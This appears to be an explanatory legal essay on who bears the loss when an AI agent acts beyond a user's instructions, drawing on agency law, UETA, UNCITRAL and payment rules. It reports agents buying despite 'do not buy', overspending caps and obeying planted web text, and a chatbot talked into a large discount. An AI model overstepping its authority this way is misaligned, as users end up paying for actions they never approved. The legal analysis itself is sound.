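# Resolving Disputes over What an AI Agent Was Authorized to Do

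## What is in dispute when an AI agent oversteps

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions for a person or firm, such as buying things, sending email, deleting files or accepting terms. A dispute over authority starts when that person or firm (the user, or what lawyers call the principal) objects that the agent had no permission to do what it did. Somebody then has to work out what the user permitted, what the agent did, and who has to pay. Most worked examples concern purchases, because payment systems have the most developed rules. The same questions come up when an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger or alters a computer system that the user only wanted it to inspect.

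In *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Fortune, 2026; first published in The Conversation), Aashis Luitel gives the example of a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway, and the user challenges the charge.

### Three accurate records

When an agent buys a shirt that a user asked it only to find, three companies hold records of what happened. The retailer has an order that came through the user's account, the agent provider (the company that supplies or runs the agent) has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. Luitel points out that all three records can be accurate and still contain nothing that links the charge to the task of finding a shirt without buying it.

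If the records show an instruction at ten o'clock and an order at four minutes past, the timing suggests that the agent placed the order but does not prove it. The user could have tapped "buy" in the retailer's own app, or a second agent with access to the same account could have placed the order. To rule these out, an investigator has to match the user, the provider and the particular agent across three sets of records, and the labels may not match. The retailer may recognize the provider without knowing which of its agents came to the site, and the payment service may file the same customer under a different number.

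The article, which Stuff (2026) also carried, proposes a task reference, an identifier unique to one job that would accompany every request the agent makes and appear in each company's records. The reference would not itself authorize anything. The provider would have to put it in a signed record with the limits the user approved, and the retailer would check the proposed purchase against those limits before taking payment. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) already does part of this for purchases, but it does not settle who bears the loss or how long each company must keep its evidence.

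Legislation is no further along. The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. It would also direct NIST, the US standards institute, to identify or develop standards for verifying that a user delegated authority. It would not expressly require a chain of evidence running from one company's systems to the next. NIST's draft paper of February 2026 starts with agents working inside organizations and leaves for later consumer agents that cross company boundaries, as in the shirt case.

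The law firm FBT Gibbons, in a series of articles on purchases by agents, finds the same scatter in other transactions. The platform has prompts, settings and traces of what the agent ran. The merchant has checkout and delivery records, the payment firm has authorization data and dispute codes, and the user has a rough memory and an account page. The firm expects most contested purchases to turn on five items:

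- the user's original instruction
- the permissions in force at the moment the agent acted
- the path by which the agent reached its choice
- the merchant's terms as they stood then, and who saw them
- the basis on which the payment went through

The permissions are easy to get wrong, since a user may have set them weeks earlier for a different task. Luitel notes that the records can fail in the same way when more is at stake than a $30 shirt, such as when an agent moves $40,000 or requests a prescription refill.

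### Five questions that run together

Asking whether a purchase was authorized raises at least five separate questions, and evidence that answers one often leaves the others unanswered.

The parties may dispute which agent acted. A retailer may know only that the request came from a certain company's software, though some sites can now learn a little more. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* that OpenAI has asked merchants to support Web Bot Auth, a method for verifying signed requests from bots. This helps merchants tell a known agent from an impostor, but it doesn't show them what the user asked the agent to do.

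The parties may dispute whom the agent acted for. The usual evidence is the account it used, but that evidence is weaker than it looks. Aaron Painter, who runs the company Nametag, says in Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* that shoppers rarely have to verify themselves again after setting up a login. An intruder's order therefore looks the same to the retailer as the customer's.

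The parties may dispute the limits of what the user authorized. Those limits are clear in the shirt case, where the instruction was "do not buy". More often the user gives an instruction like "reorder the usual printer toner", an example from FBT Gibbons. In that example, the usual toner is out of stock, so the agent buys a substitute from a new merchant and pays extra for overnight delivery. The platform can show that the order stayed under the spending threshold and followed the substitution rule, but the office manager can fairly answer that "the usual" did not include a new merchant or an extra charge for overnight delivery.

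The parties may disagree about what the agent did. Purchases tend to be well documented because the retailer and the payment service each keep their own record of the order. Other actions can be much harder to reconstruct. Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that an agent's action may leave no trace outside the agent's own log, and that the agent may also record its own approvals.

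The parties may dispute whether a user is bound by a deal the user never permitted. The law can hold the user to such a deal, for instance where the user gave the other side good reason to believe the agent had the power to make it. This is called apparent authority, while actual authority rests on what the user communicated to the agent. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a story from social media in which a customer spent an hour talking a small British firm's chatbot into an 80% discount. The chatbot produced a coupon code, and the customer placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which was later cancelled. The chatbot had no actual authority to give discounts, but that doesn't settle whether the firm could walk away from the order. In this dispute, the outsider wants the agent's act to stand.

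Distinguishing the five explains why a merchant's standard defense can fail to address what is in dispute. An authenticated session, a confirmed payment and a delivered parcel are good evidence about the account and about what happened. That evidence was adequate when the person logged in was also the person choosing what to buy. But the user in the shirt case can concede all of this and still say that the agent was told not to buy.

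### Who argues with whom

The same shirt can produce three different disputes, and the user may do well in one and badly in another.

In a dispute with the bank, the user asks for a refund on the ground that the payment was unauthorized. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's alert to clients, treats this dispute as largely settled in the United States, mostly against the user. It says that someone who gives payment credentials to a third party, human or software, is liable for the resulting payments unless the bank had notice that the permission had ended or broke its own security procedures. On that view, having told the agent not to buy does not help the user, because the bank never received that instruction. FBT Gibbons, however, treats it as an open question whether a payment is unauthorized when a consumer switched an agent on in general but never approved the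 particular charge. Credit and debit cards also give shoppers different grounds for a dispute, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a report from a November banking conference. The bank may see what the agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized.

The user's complaint against the agent provider is that the agent disobeyed or used bad judgment. Goodwin sees the real risk in this kind of dispute. The payment statutes do not cover the relationship between user and provider, so these disputes have to be decided case by case under general legal principles, based on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. Goodwin's example is a flight that satisfies every preference the user selected but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck bags and catch the connection. The user never ruled out such a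 short layover and probably wouldn't have thought to. The shirt is a simpler breach, but the company that the user is accusing holds the best evidence of the instruction.

At the conference that PYMNTS covered, a New York enforcement attorney proposed that AI providers bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, lists five parties who could bear the loss when an agent stays within its spending authority but strays from what the user asked for: the user who gave a vague instruction, the provider whose model misread it, the merchant whose own agent extracted worse terms, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment firm that executed the transaction. No rule yet establishes which of them is liable.

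The third opponent is the counterparty, the merchant or other outside party with whom the agent dealt. The retailer received a valid order, shipped a shirt and never saw the restriction. It may be drawn into the dispute even if the user complains only to the bank. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) explains that a card issuer generally refunds the cardholder first, then may pass the loss back toward the merchant through a chargeback, unless the merchant can produce enough evidence that the transaction was properly authorized. The burden can therefore fall on the party that knows least about what the user told the agent. Goodwin notes that large merchants can shift that risk by contract to the platform that runs the agent, while small ones have less leverage. Merchants also reasonably worry that a buyer who simply dislikes the shirt will say the agent exceeded its orders.

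Card networks built their dispute rules for two parties, the consumer and the merchant, but an AI agent can now act between them. Jack Forestell, Visa's chief product and strategy officer, told Ortutay and Sweet (2026), in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*, that Visa will keep asking whether the consumer intended the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. He said things might change if both were in order but "something happened in the middle that caused a problem."

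### Logs, hashes and signatures

Much of the argument over evidence depends on a few technical mechanisms, including logs. A log is a list of events that a system records as they occur, usually with the time and details such as which tool the agent used, the recipient or amount, and whose account it used. A plain log is an ordinary file, so whoever controls it can edit it.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash or fingerprint, that can be used to detect edits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing even one comma gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. In a worked example by Zhao and colleagues, a firm's mail gateway computes the hash of every attachment it delivers. An auditor can then compare that hash with the hash of the approved document to check that the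 firm sent the document somebody approved.

A hash chain extends this to a whole log. Write *H* for the hash function and *e*ₙ for the *n*th entry. The log stores with each entry the value

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁ ‖ *e*ₙ),

where ‖ means that the previous hash and the new entry are joined end to end. If someone alters entry 5 in a log of 100, *h*₅ changes, and so does every later value up to *h*₁₀₀. Anyone who kept a copy of the old *h*₁₀₀ will see the mismatch. If nobody outside kept one, the operator can alter entry 5, recompute the remaining values in well under a second, and present a chain that checks out perfectly. The protection depends on an outsider holding a recent value, known as a checkpoint. Commercial interest in such logs is growing: Zorz (2026), in *Halo-record*, describes an open-source audit trail that an agent vendor runs but cannot edit, and that the customer can verify.

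Even a well-anchored chain protects only entries that were written to the log. If an event was never logged, no link breaks, so Zhao and colleagues insist on separating integrity (nobody altered the entries) from completeness (every relevant event has an entry).

To create a digital signature, the signer's software combines a private key with the hash of the document. The signer gives out a matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this content. It does not show that the content is true or, by itself, when it was signed. If the agent provider produces a signed entry reading "do not buy", the retailer can be confident that the entry came from the provider and that nobody has changed it since. The retailer would need other evidence to tell whether the provider wrote it before the purchase or after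 the complaint.

### Why a valid token does not show permission for the task

The remaining device is the access token, which lets an application act on a user's account at another service. Many websites issue these tokens under a standard called OAuth, so that users don't have to give the application their password. The user signs in at the service that holds the account and approves a list of things the application may do. An authorization server records that permission, called a grant, and issues a token. The application presents the token with each request, and the service checks that the token is genuine, has not expired, and covers that kind of request.

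Today's instruction appears nowhere in that sequence. The user may have approved checkout weeks ago, when linking the agent to the shop. This morning the user typed "find a shirt, do not buy it" into the agent provider's interface, and the restriction stayed there, as Luitel explains. At checkout, the retailer checks whether the token permits purchases and correctly finds that it does. The dispute is about whether the task permitted a purchase. It did not, but the system never checked.

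A token is stronger evidence of permission when the grant behind it is narrower. A grant for "purchases" covers almost anything the agent buys. In Zhao and colleagues' email example, the firm's policy requires a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must approve that grant before the agent sends anything. Proof of such a grant comes much closer to proving that the particular email was permitted.

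ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, achieves a similar closeness by asking the user to approve every purchase. According to Pogorelec, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network issues a payment token, a substitute card number unrelated to an access token, only after that approval. An agent that had to pay this way could not have bought the shirt without the user's knowledge. But Wagman expects users to approve instructions instead of individual transactions, arguing that an agent that must ask about each purchase is only a faster checkout button. Forestell imagines a user who has approved a thousand purchases and whose agent then offers to stop checking. If they are right, the shirt problem will recur on a larger scale.

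### Six approaches

Under agency law, the rules for those who act on behalf of others, authority depends on what the user communicated to the agent and to the counterparty. Loss rules shorten that inquiry by fixing in advance which party pays. Signed mandates, such as those in AP2, are meant to provide verifiable proof that the user authorized the particular purchase, in a machine-readable record that an arbiter can later compare with what the agent bought. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending OAuth so that an agent carries a credential stating which system it is and what its user has permitted. Zhao and colleagues look instead to independent records, which the agent does not write. Such a record is even stronger evidence if the agent's operator does not control its writer either. The parties can also agree beforehand who will decide a dispute and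 by what tests, as members of a card network already do.

These approaches differ on two questions. The first is whether a recorded limit or approval shows what the user wanted or only what the user clicked. The second is who must prove authority when the records are incomplete, since a missing record has to count against one of the parties.

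## Deciding by agency law

Courts developed agency law for employees, brokers and company officers, who can also exceed their instructions. The case for applying it to AI agents is that courts have already done the difficult work of devising the tests. These tests separate what the user told the agent, what the merchant had reason to believe, and how the user behaved after finding out what the agent had done, so an arbiter could apply them to the evidence unchanged.

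The usual American statement of the tests is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that courts often follow although it is not a statute. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as the relationship that exists when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. Both must be persons, and an AI agent is not one. The tests are still worth applying to AI agents because much of the evidence they require is about the user and the merchant.

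### What each test needs

An agent has actual authority to take an action if, when it acts, it reasonably believes from the user's words or conduct that the user wants it to do so. Wishes the user never expressed don't limit that authority. If the agent unreasonably misreads the user, it gains no authority from the misreading, even a sincere one. To prove or disprove actual authority, a party needs the user's exact instruction, the time it was given, and any other information the agent relied on, such as saved preferences or an earlier correction. The agent provider's conversation log is the most likely place to find all of this. A summary the agent writes afterwards is weaker evidence because it is an interpretation.

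Few instructions cover everything, and courts fill the gaps with implied authority, which also lets an agent do what is incidental to the task or reasonably necessary for it. According to Lumen Learning, a publisher of course materials, this authority depends on the customs of the business and what the agent knows about the assignment, among other things. In the toner dispute that FBT Gibbons describes, the question is whether "reorder the usual" implied authority to use a new merchant and accept a charge for overnight delivery. Past orders would be the best evidence. If the office has paid for overnight delivery every time the toner ran out, the agent read the instruction sensibly. The choice of a new merchant is harder to justify if the office has used one supplier for six years.

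Actual authority can also end without anyone revoking it. Under the Restatement, it ends once circumstances have changed so much that the agent should conclude the user would no longer agree. This rule helps a user who gave permission weeks earlier for a different task, if the records show what that task was.

Actual and apparent authority both require a reasonable belief that traces back to the principal, as Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains, but actual authority depends on the agent's belief and apparent authority on the third party's, here the merchant's. Because the merchant's belief must trace back to the user, an agent that tells a shop "my user lets me spend up to $500" does not create apparent authority by that message alone. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, likewise states that apparent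 agency can never arise solely from what the alleged agent did. It also requires that the third party relied on the belief to its detriment, which the Restatement's definition does not.

The merchant therefore needs evidence of the user's own conduct, such as linking the agent to a shop account or paying without complaint for the agent's earlier purchases. Apparent authority can also outlast actual authority. If a user withdraws permission in the provider's app without the shop finding out, the shop can still hold the user to the agent's next order, unless it had reason to know that permission had been withdrawn.

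Estoppel covers a user who never signalled that the agent had authority but is to blame for the merchant's belief that it did. If the merchant justifiably changed its position because of that belief, the user is liable for carelessly causing it, or for knowing of it and taking no reasonable steps to correct it. Alerts are good evidence for estoppel. If the user opened an order notice hours before the parcel left the warehouse, records of those two times would prove most of what estoppel requires.

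*Ratification*, by Deborah DeMott, the law professor who drafted the Restatement as its Reporter, defines ratification as the principal's own expression of assent to an earlier unauthorized act. The act then binds the principal as if the agent had held actual authority at the time. Keeping the goods is the standard example of conduct that expresses assent, but the user must first know the material facts. The merchant therefore needs evidence of both what the user knew and what the user did, such as a receipt that the user opened, a delivery record, or a return window that closed with no request. A receipt sent to a mailbox that only the agent reads would be weak evidence that the user knew about the purchase.

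If the agent had no power to bind the user, the merchant can bring a claim against the agent instead. A person who purports to make a contract for someone else implicitly promises the other side that they have authority to make it. Ham's *Breach of Warranty of Authority* takes this rule from the Restatement, and Singapore Law Watch gives the same rule for Singapore. The merchant has to show that the agent claimed to be acting for the user, that it lacked the power to do so, and that the merchant lost money. An order in the user's name is evidence of the first point, and the user's successful defense establishes the second. The merchant has no claim if it knew the agent lacked authority.

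According to the law firm Daeryun Law, agents must also keep and provide accurate accounts of the money and property they handle. This is the closest thing in agency law to a duty to keep logs. A user would prove a breach by comparing bank and merchant records with the agent's ledger and finding missing or wrong entries. The duty is much more useful in disputes over purchases, where money moves, than in disputes over a confidential email sent to the wrong person.

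### A $30 cap, three ways

Change Luitel's shirt example so that the user does want to buy. The instruction is "buy me a shirt for no more than $30", and the agent orders one for $45. Actual authority is missing whatever the merchant knew, since nobody could reasonably read that instruction as permission to spend $45. (A $29 shirt with $6 shipping would make a better argument.)

Suppose first that the merchant knew the cap, because it was in a signed record sent with the order or because the agent mentioned it to the shop's own chatbot. The merchant could not reasonably believe that the agent had authority to spend $45, so apparent authority fails. Estoppel also fails, because the merchant's reliance was not justified. The user sends the shirt back and owes nothing. The deciding evidence is a message showing that the cap reached the merchant before it accepted the order. If the shop's software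 received the cap in a field it never checks, the shop has only a weak claim that it didn't know, since a reasonable merchant reads what its customers send.

If the merchant did not know about the cap, it will usually win, because it could reasonably believe the agent was authorized to buy the shirt. The user linked the agent to the account and allowed it to make purchases, and $45 is an ordinary price for a shirt. A limit the user gave only to the agent does not make the merchant's belief less reasonable. The user owes the $45 and has a complaint against whoever supplied the agent.

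A merchant can hardly form a belief about an agent's authority if it doesn't know that an agent is involved. This can happen because many agents work inside the user's own logged-in session. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes how the AI company Perplexity kept letting its browser agent shop on Amazon after Amazon objected, without sending the label that would have identified it. The closest rule in the American Law Institute's text concerns the undisclosed principal, someone who deals through an agent while the other side thinks the agent is dealing for itself. Such a principal can't rely on private instructions that limit the agent's authority to less than the other side would reasonably have expected if it had known about the principal.

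That rule doesn't fit exactly, because it assumes a merchant who mistakes the agent for the buyer, while the online shop mistakes the agent's clicks for the buyer's own. But the reason for the rule, that a hidden instruction shouldn't defeat an ordinary-looking deal, applies just as well. A court that rejected the analogy could reach the same result through contract law, which generally holds people to what their conduct reasonably conveys.

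Now suppose the user opens the parcel, sees a receipt for $45, wears the shirt for a month and then disputes the charge. The user has ratified the purchase, so it no longer matters whether the merchant knew about the $30 cap. The user also can't keep the shirt and pay only $30, because ratification covers the whole transaction. Ratification is harder to prove when someone buys several things a week through an agent and never looks at the receipts, because delivery alone doesn't show that the user knew the price. Courts can treat a principal who chose not to look as having accepted the risk, but the merchant would still need evidence of that choice.

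### An agent that is not a person

Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, states that a machine or computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. DeMott has since reached the same conclusion about current AI, in an article that Mik (2026) reviews in *A Warning on Agentic AI*. DeMott calls such a system "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user". Agency requires two persons who consent to it. The agent owes the principal loyalty and can be liable for losses, so it needs assets. Software has no legal capacity and no assets, and in DeMott's view its ability to work unsupervised makes no legal difference.

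This objection weakens some of the tests much more than others. It barely affects ratification and estoppel, which depend mainly on how the user and the merchant behaved. Apparent authority is also fairly resistant, because the Restatement defines it as a power held by "an agent or other actor", and DeMott thinks it could be a basis for liability when someone holds out a tool that isn't a person. The objection is more serious for actual authority, which depends on the agent's understanding, and for the warranty and the duty to account, which require somebody who can owe and pay.

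For actual authority, an arbiter has to decide whose reasonable understanding counts. The arbiter could consider how a competent human assistant would have read the user's words, what the user had learned to expect from the software, or what the provider designed it to do. These standards can lead to different results. In the toner example, a human assistant might have called the office manager before paying for overnight delivery. But the manager may have known that the agent always substitutes, and the platform's substitution rule allowed the purchase.

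The human-assistant standard is probably the best of these. The Restatement already requires that the agent's reading be reasonable, and an arbiter can judge that from the instruction and its context without looking inside the model. The standard also handles cases where an agent obeys text planted on a web page, such as a notice that the user has raised the cap. The user didn't write the notice, so it can't create actual authority. However, the standard drops the requirement that the agent actually believed it had permission. A human agent can testify about that belief under oath, but an AI agent can only generate an explanation, which may not describe what produced the purchase.

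The warranty of authority is harder to apply. Software can't pay damages, and a provider that only supplied a program has not purported to contract on anyone's behalf. But a provider is a legal person, so it could become the user's agent by agreeing to act for the user and under the user's control. It would then owe the duties that the American Law Institute lists for agents, including the duty to stay within actual authority and to follow lawful instructions. It would also have to account for the user's money, and a merchant could sue it on the warranty. Whether it made such an agreement depends largely on its terms of service, which a provider has good reason to word so that they don't create one. Without that agreement, a merchant who loses to the user has nobody left to sue, whereas if the user had sent an employee, the merchant could sue the employee.

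If the law treated AI systems as agents, it would also charge users, like other principals, with notice of facts that their agents know and that are material to the agents' duties. Users may not want this, since an agent that read every page of a merchant's terms would put the user on notice of them. According to Mik, DeMott recognizes that the rule could simplify litigation, because outsiders find it hard to prove what a principal knew. Mik doubts that a rule developed around what people remember transfers to information held in a neural network, which is difficult to extract.

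Mik also disagrees with DeMott about apparent authority. The doctrine requires a third party to see two entities, a principal and someone acting for it, and she doubts that customers see a company's shopping bot as separate from the company. The doctrine would be even harder to apply if the tool ran invisibly in the background or dealt with another AI agent. She adds that it may be redundant, because if the software is a tool, the person who uses it is liable anyway.

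Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, takes a list of what can go wrong from agency law and looks to software design for remedies. One remedy is client-server architecture, in which a program can only send requests that another computer grants or refuses. Riedl considers this arguably stronger, for several of these problems, than the law's discipline of human agents. A payment server that refuses any charge over $30 would have prevented the dispute over the shirt, but such a server would not help an arbiter decide the dispute over the toner, where the user never stated the limit.

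### Attribution in place of authority

Lawmakers have mostly answered the objection by leaving the agent out of the analysis. They treat software as a tool, so an order it places is the user's order. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA), a 1999 model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, takes this approach. Every US state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

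Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act provides that "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. According to the official comment, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. Section 9 attributes an electronic record, such as an order, to a person if it was that person's act, and the comment says a person's acts include those of their software. The preface adds that machines' actions bind the people who use them, whether or not a human reviewed the transaction.

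That seems to favor the merchant in the dispute over the $45 shirt, but it may not settle it. The comment illustrates attribution with a computer programmed to order goods "within particular parameters", and a purchase above the user's cap falls outside them. Even when Section 9 attributes an order to the user, the order's effect still depends on the circumstances, the parties' agreement and other law. The drafters wrote that they were leaving existing rules on attribution and contract alone. UETA therefore defeats a user's argument that a machine made the deal, but it does much less against the argument that the machine had no permission. To resolve that argument, the arbiter still needs agency law or the law of mistake.

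The drafters assumed that electronic agents would work only within preset instructions. But they noted that AI might one day produce programs able to act autonomously, and they left courts free to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly.

Section 10, on errors, gives users limited protection. An individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent can undo the order if that agent offered no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must give prompt notice, return the goods and have had no benefit from them. This rule does not help the shirt buyer, who made no error but whose own agent overspent. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws left errors by electronic agents mostly to the general law of mistake.

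Another part of section 10 might help the buyer. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and one of them skips it, the other can avoid an order that the procedure would have caught. A shop that had agreed to check each order against the user's cap, and didn't, would risk having the buyer avoid the order. But the section covers only changes and errors in transmission between the parties, and an agent's choice of an expensive shirt may not count as either. The drafters give a fairly close example, in which a buyer's computer system turns an order for 100 widgets into an order for 1,000. That buyer, however, sent an exact order that a court can compare with what arrived, while the shirt buyer gave only a limit.

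A newer text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025), addresses AI directly. UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, adopted it in July 2024 and later published it with a guide for legislators. The model law has no force until a country enacts it. It covers both deterministic systems and non-deterministic ones, which can give different outputs for the same input.

Article 7 attributes a system's action according to any procedure the parties have agreed on. Otherwise, it attributes the action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. An unexpected outcome does not by itself prevent attribution. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft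 for businesses that want to agree on terms in advance. The European Law Institute has not yet approved it.

Attribution under article 7 only identifies the person behind the output. UNCITRAL is explicit that the article does not decide liability, does not displace the law of agency and does not affect a user's claim against the company that supplied the system. Its optional article 8 comes closer to deciding who wins. The starting point is that a party using an automated system in trade bears the risk of what the system does. Article 8 then relieves that party of an unexpected action on two conditions, unless the parties have agreed otherwise:

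- the party could not reasonably have expected the action
- the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the party did not expect it

Article 8 extends to programming errors and third-party interference, so it could cover an agent misled by planted text.

If the merchant did not know the cap, the second condition fails and the user pays, as under apparent authority. If the merchant did know, the second condition is easy to meet, but the first may not be. That first condition is judged objectively, and information the user received about the system can count. So if the provider warned that its agent sometimes overspends, the merchant could argue that the user should have expected a $45 shirt. Under agency law, a merchant who knows the cap can't rely on authority to exceed it, however predictable the overspending was. A user in that position would do better to argue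 agency law, which article 8 leaves available.

The choice matters more when the order is absurd. Suppose the agent buys 400 shirts. Under agency law, the merchant can hold the user to the order only if it reasonably believed that an ordinary shopper had authorized 400 shirts, which is unlikely. Under attribution, the order is the user's, and the user can escape it only through article 8 or the law of mistake. That should be easy against a shopkeeper who saw the order and guessed that something was wrong. When the shop's side is automated too, the user has to establish what the shop "knew", even though nobody may have seen the order before it shipped.

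### What courts have decided so far

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) addresses whose knowledge counts when a program makes a contract. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange on which B2C2 traded by algorithm. A fault in Quoine's software led to trades at about 250 times the market rate, which gave B2C2 a windfall. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that the traders on the other side had been mistaken and that their mistake invalidated the trades.

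The majority held Quoine liable. According to Asia Law Network, the court found that the traders were wrong about how the platform worked, and that such a mistake does not undo a contract. In any case, B2C2 didn't know of any mistake. As the law firm RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains, the court looked for that knowledge in B2C2's programmer, because a deterministic program generally does only what its programmer set it to do. The programmer would have needed to know that only a mistaken party would accept the program's offer, and to have acted to exploit that. The court considered the programmer's knowledge from when the program was written until the contract was formed, according to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*. Jonathan Mance, the dissenting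 judge, would have considered what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

Nobody in *Quoine* claimed that B2C2's program had exceeded its instructions, so the case isn't a ruling on authority. Still, Mance's approach would help the buyer of the 400 shirts, while the majority's would make them harder to return, because the person who programmed the shop's checkout probably never imagined such an order and so didn't know of any mistake.

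The majority's method also works poorly for AI agents. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* points out that each step of a deterministic algorithm traces back to a decision by its programmer. That is not true of an agent built on a language model. B2C2's programmer also worked for B2C2, whereas the engineers who build an AI agent usually work for the provider and don't know the user. Their knowledge may show what the agent could do, but it doesn't show what this user allowed it to do.

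In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the outsider relied on a chatbot's answer. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, read in the answer on Air Canada's website that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. According to a page linked in the answer, the policy did not cover requests made after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied for the reduced fare, but Air Canada refused. Before the tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. Moffatt won $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

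The Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt* as a case of negligent misrepresentation, because Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its chatbot's information was accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal didn't consider whether the chatbot had authority to change the fare rules or had made a binding offer, so the decision doesn't prove that a company must honor what its chatbot offers, though people often cite it for that. The customer in Hinojosa's story, who talked a chatbot into a discount, would have more trouble showing reasonable reliance. The decision mostly works against a user who wants to escape a purchase, since the tribunal rejected the idea that software is a separate entity that can take the blame.

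Perplexity's dispute with Amazon produced a similar ruling in 2026. In March a federal district court barred Perplexity's browser agent from Amazon's site under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law. The JOLT Digest explains that the judge distinguished the user's consent from the platform's authorization, which Amazon had withdrawn. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports the court's holding that on these facts the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the site. The Ninth Circuit left that ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

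The ruling concerns access to computers, not the power to make contracts, but merchants could still use it. The court described the agent as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". If the user is the one who visits the shop through that tool, a merchant could easily argue that the user is also the one who buys. The judges did not reach that conclusion. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes their statement that they were not establishing a new legal regime for agentic AI. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they also noted that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents.

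## Assigning the loss by rule

The inquiry that agency law requires of an arbiter can easily cost more than the purchase. A rule can instead set in advance who pays, based on facts that are quick to check, such as whether the user had shared the card details and when the bank learned of the problem. The arbiter may then never need to read the user's conversation with the agent.

Payment law has worked this way for decades. In 1978 Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which limits what consumers can lose to unauthorized transfers. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the trade group for American retail banks, credits the act with giving people the confidence to move from cash and checks to electronic payments.

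One argument for loss rules is that they work as insurance. A company that handles millions of payments can spread the cost of occasional mistakes over all of them, which a single shopper can't do. Another is that a party that knows it will have to pay has a reason to prevent the mistake. Both arguments depend on choosing the right party to bear the loss, and both are strongest for payments, where the loss is a known sum. No comparable rule sets a value on the loss when an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger.

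### A $900 laptop under three American rules

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a laptop for no more than $600, and the agent buys one for $900. The user gave the limit only in the agent provider's app, and the merchant delivered exactly what the agent ordered. In the United States, who bears the loss depends on how the agent paid. Regulation E covers debit cards and electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, Regulation Z covers credit cards, and Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted, covers wires and payment orders from businesses.

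| How the agent paid | What the user can lose if a thief makes the payment | Who bears the $900 if the user's own agent overspends |
|---|---|---|
| Debit card or transfer (Regulation E) | $50 if the user reports a lost or stolen card within two business days, otherwise up to $500; no cap on later transfers once a statement has gone unreported for 60 days | Probably the user |
| Credit card (Regulation Z) | $50 | Probably the user, or the merchant if the user does not accept the laptop |
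| Wire or business payment (Article 4A) | The full amount, if the bank followed the agreed security procedure and the thief got in through the customer | The user |

Regulation E's caps apply only to unauthorized transfers. A transfer does not count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the card, password or other "access device" to the person who made it, unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. The official commentary makes the consumer fully liable even if that person, such as a relative or co-worker, exceeds the authority the consumer gave. Goodwin applies this exclusion to AI agents, which would leave the user to bear the full $900 loss.

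A credit card user loses the $50 cap on liability if whoever used the card had "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to do so. The agent had no actual authority to spend $900, but it probably had apparent authority, as it did with the $45 shirt when the merchant didn't know about the spending cap. Goodwin thinks the standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its actual authority, while the Consumer Bankers Association calls the point unclear at best. Regulation Z's official commentary supports Goodwin's reading, because it makes cardholders liable when a relative or co-worker exceeds their permission to use the card.

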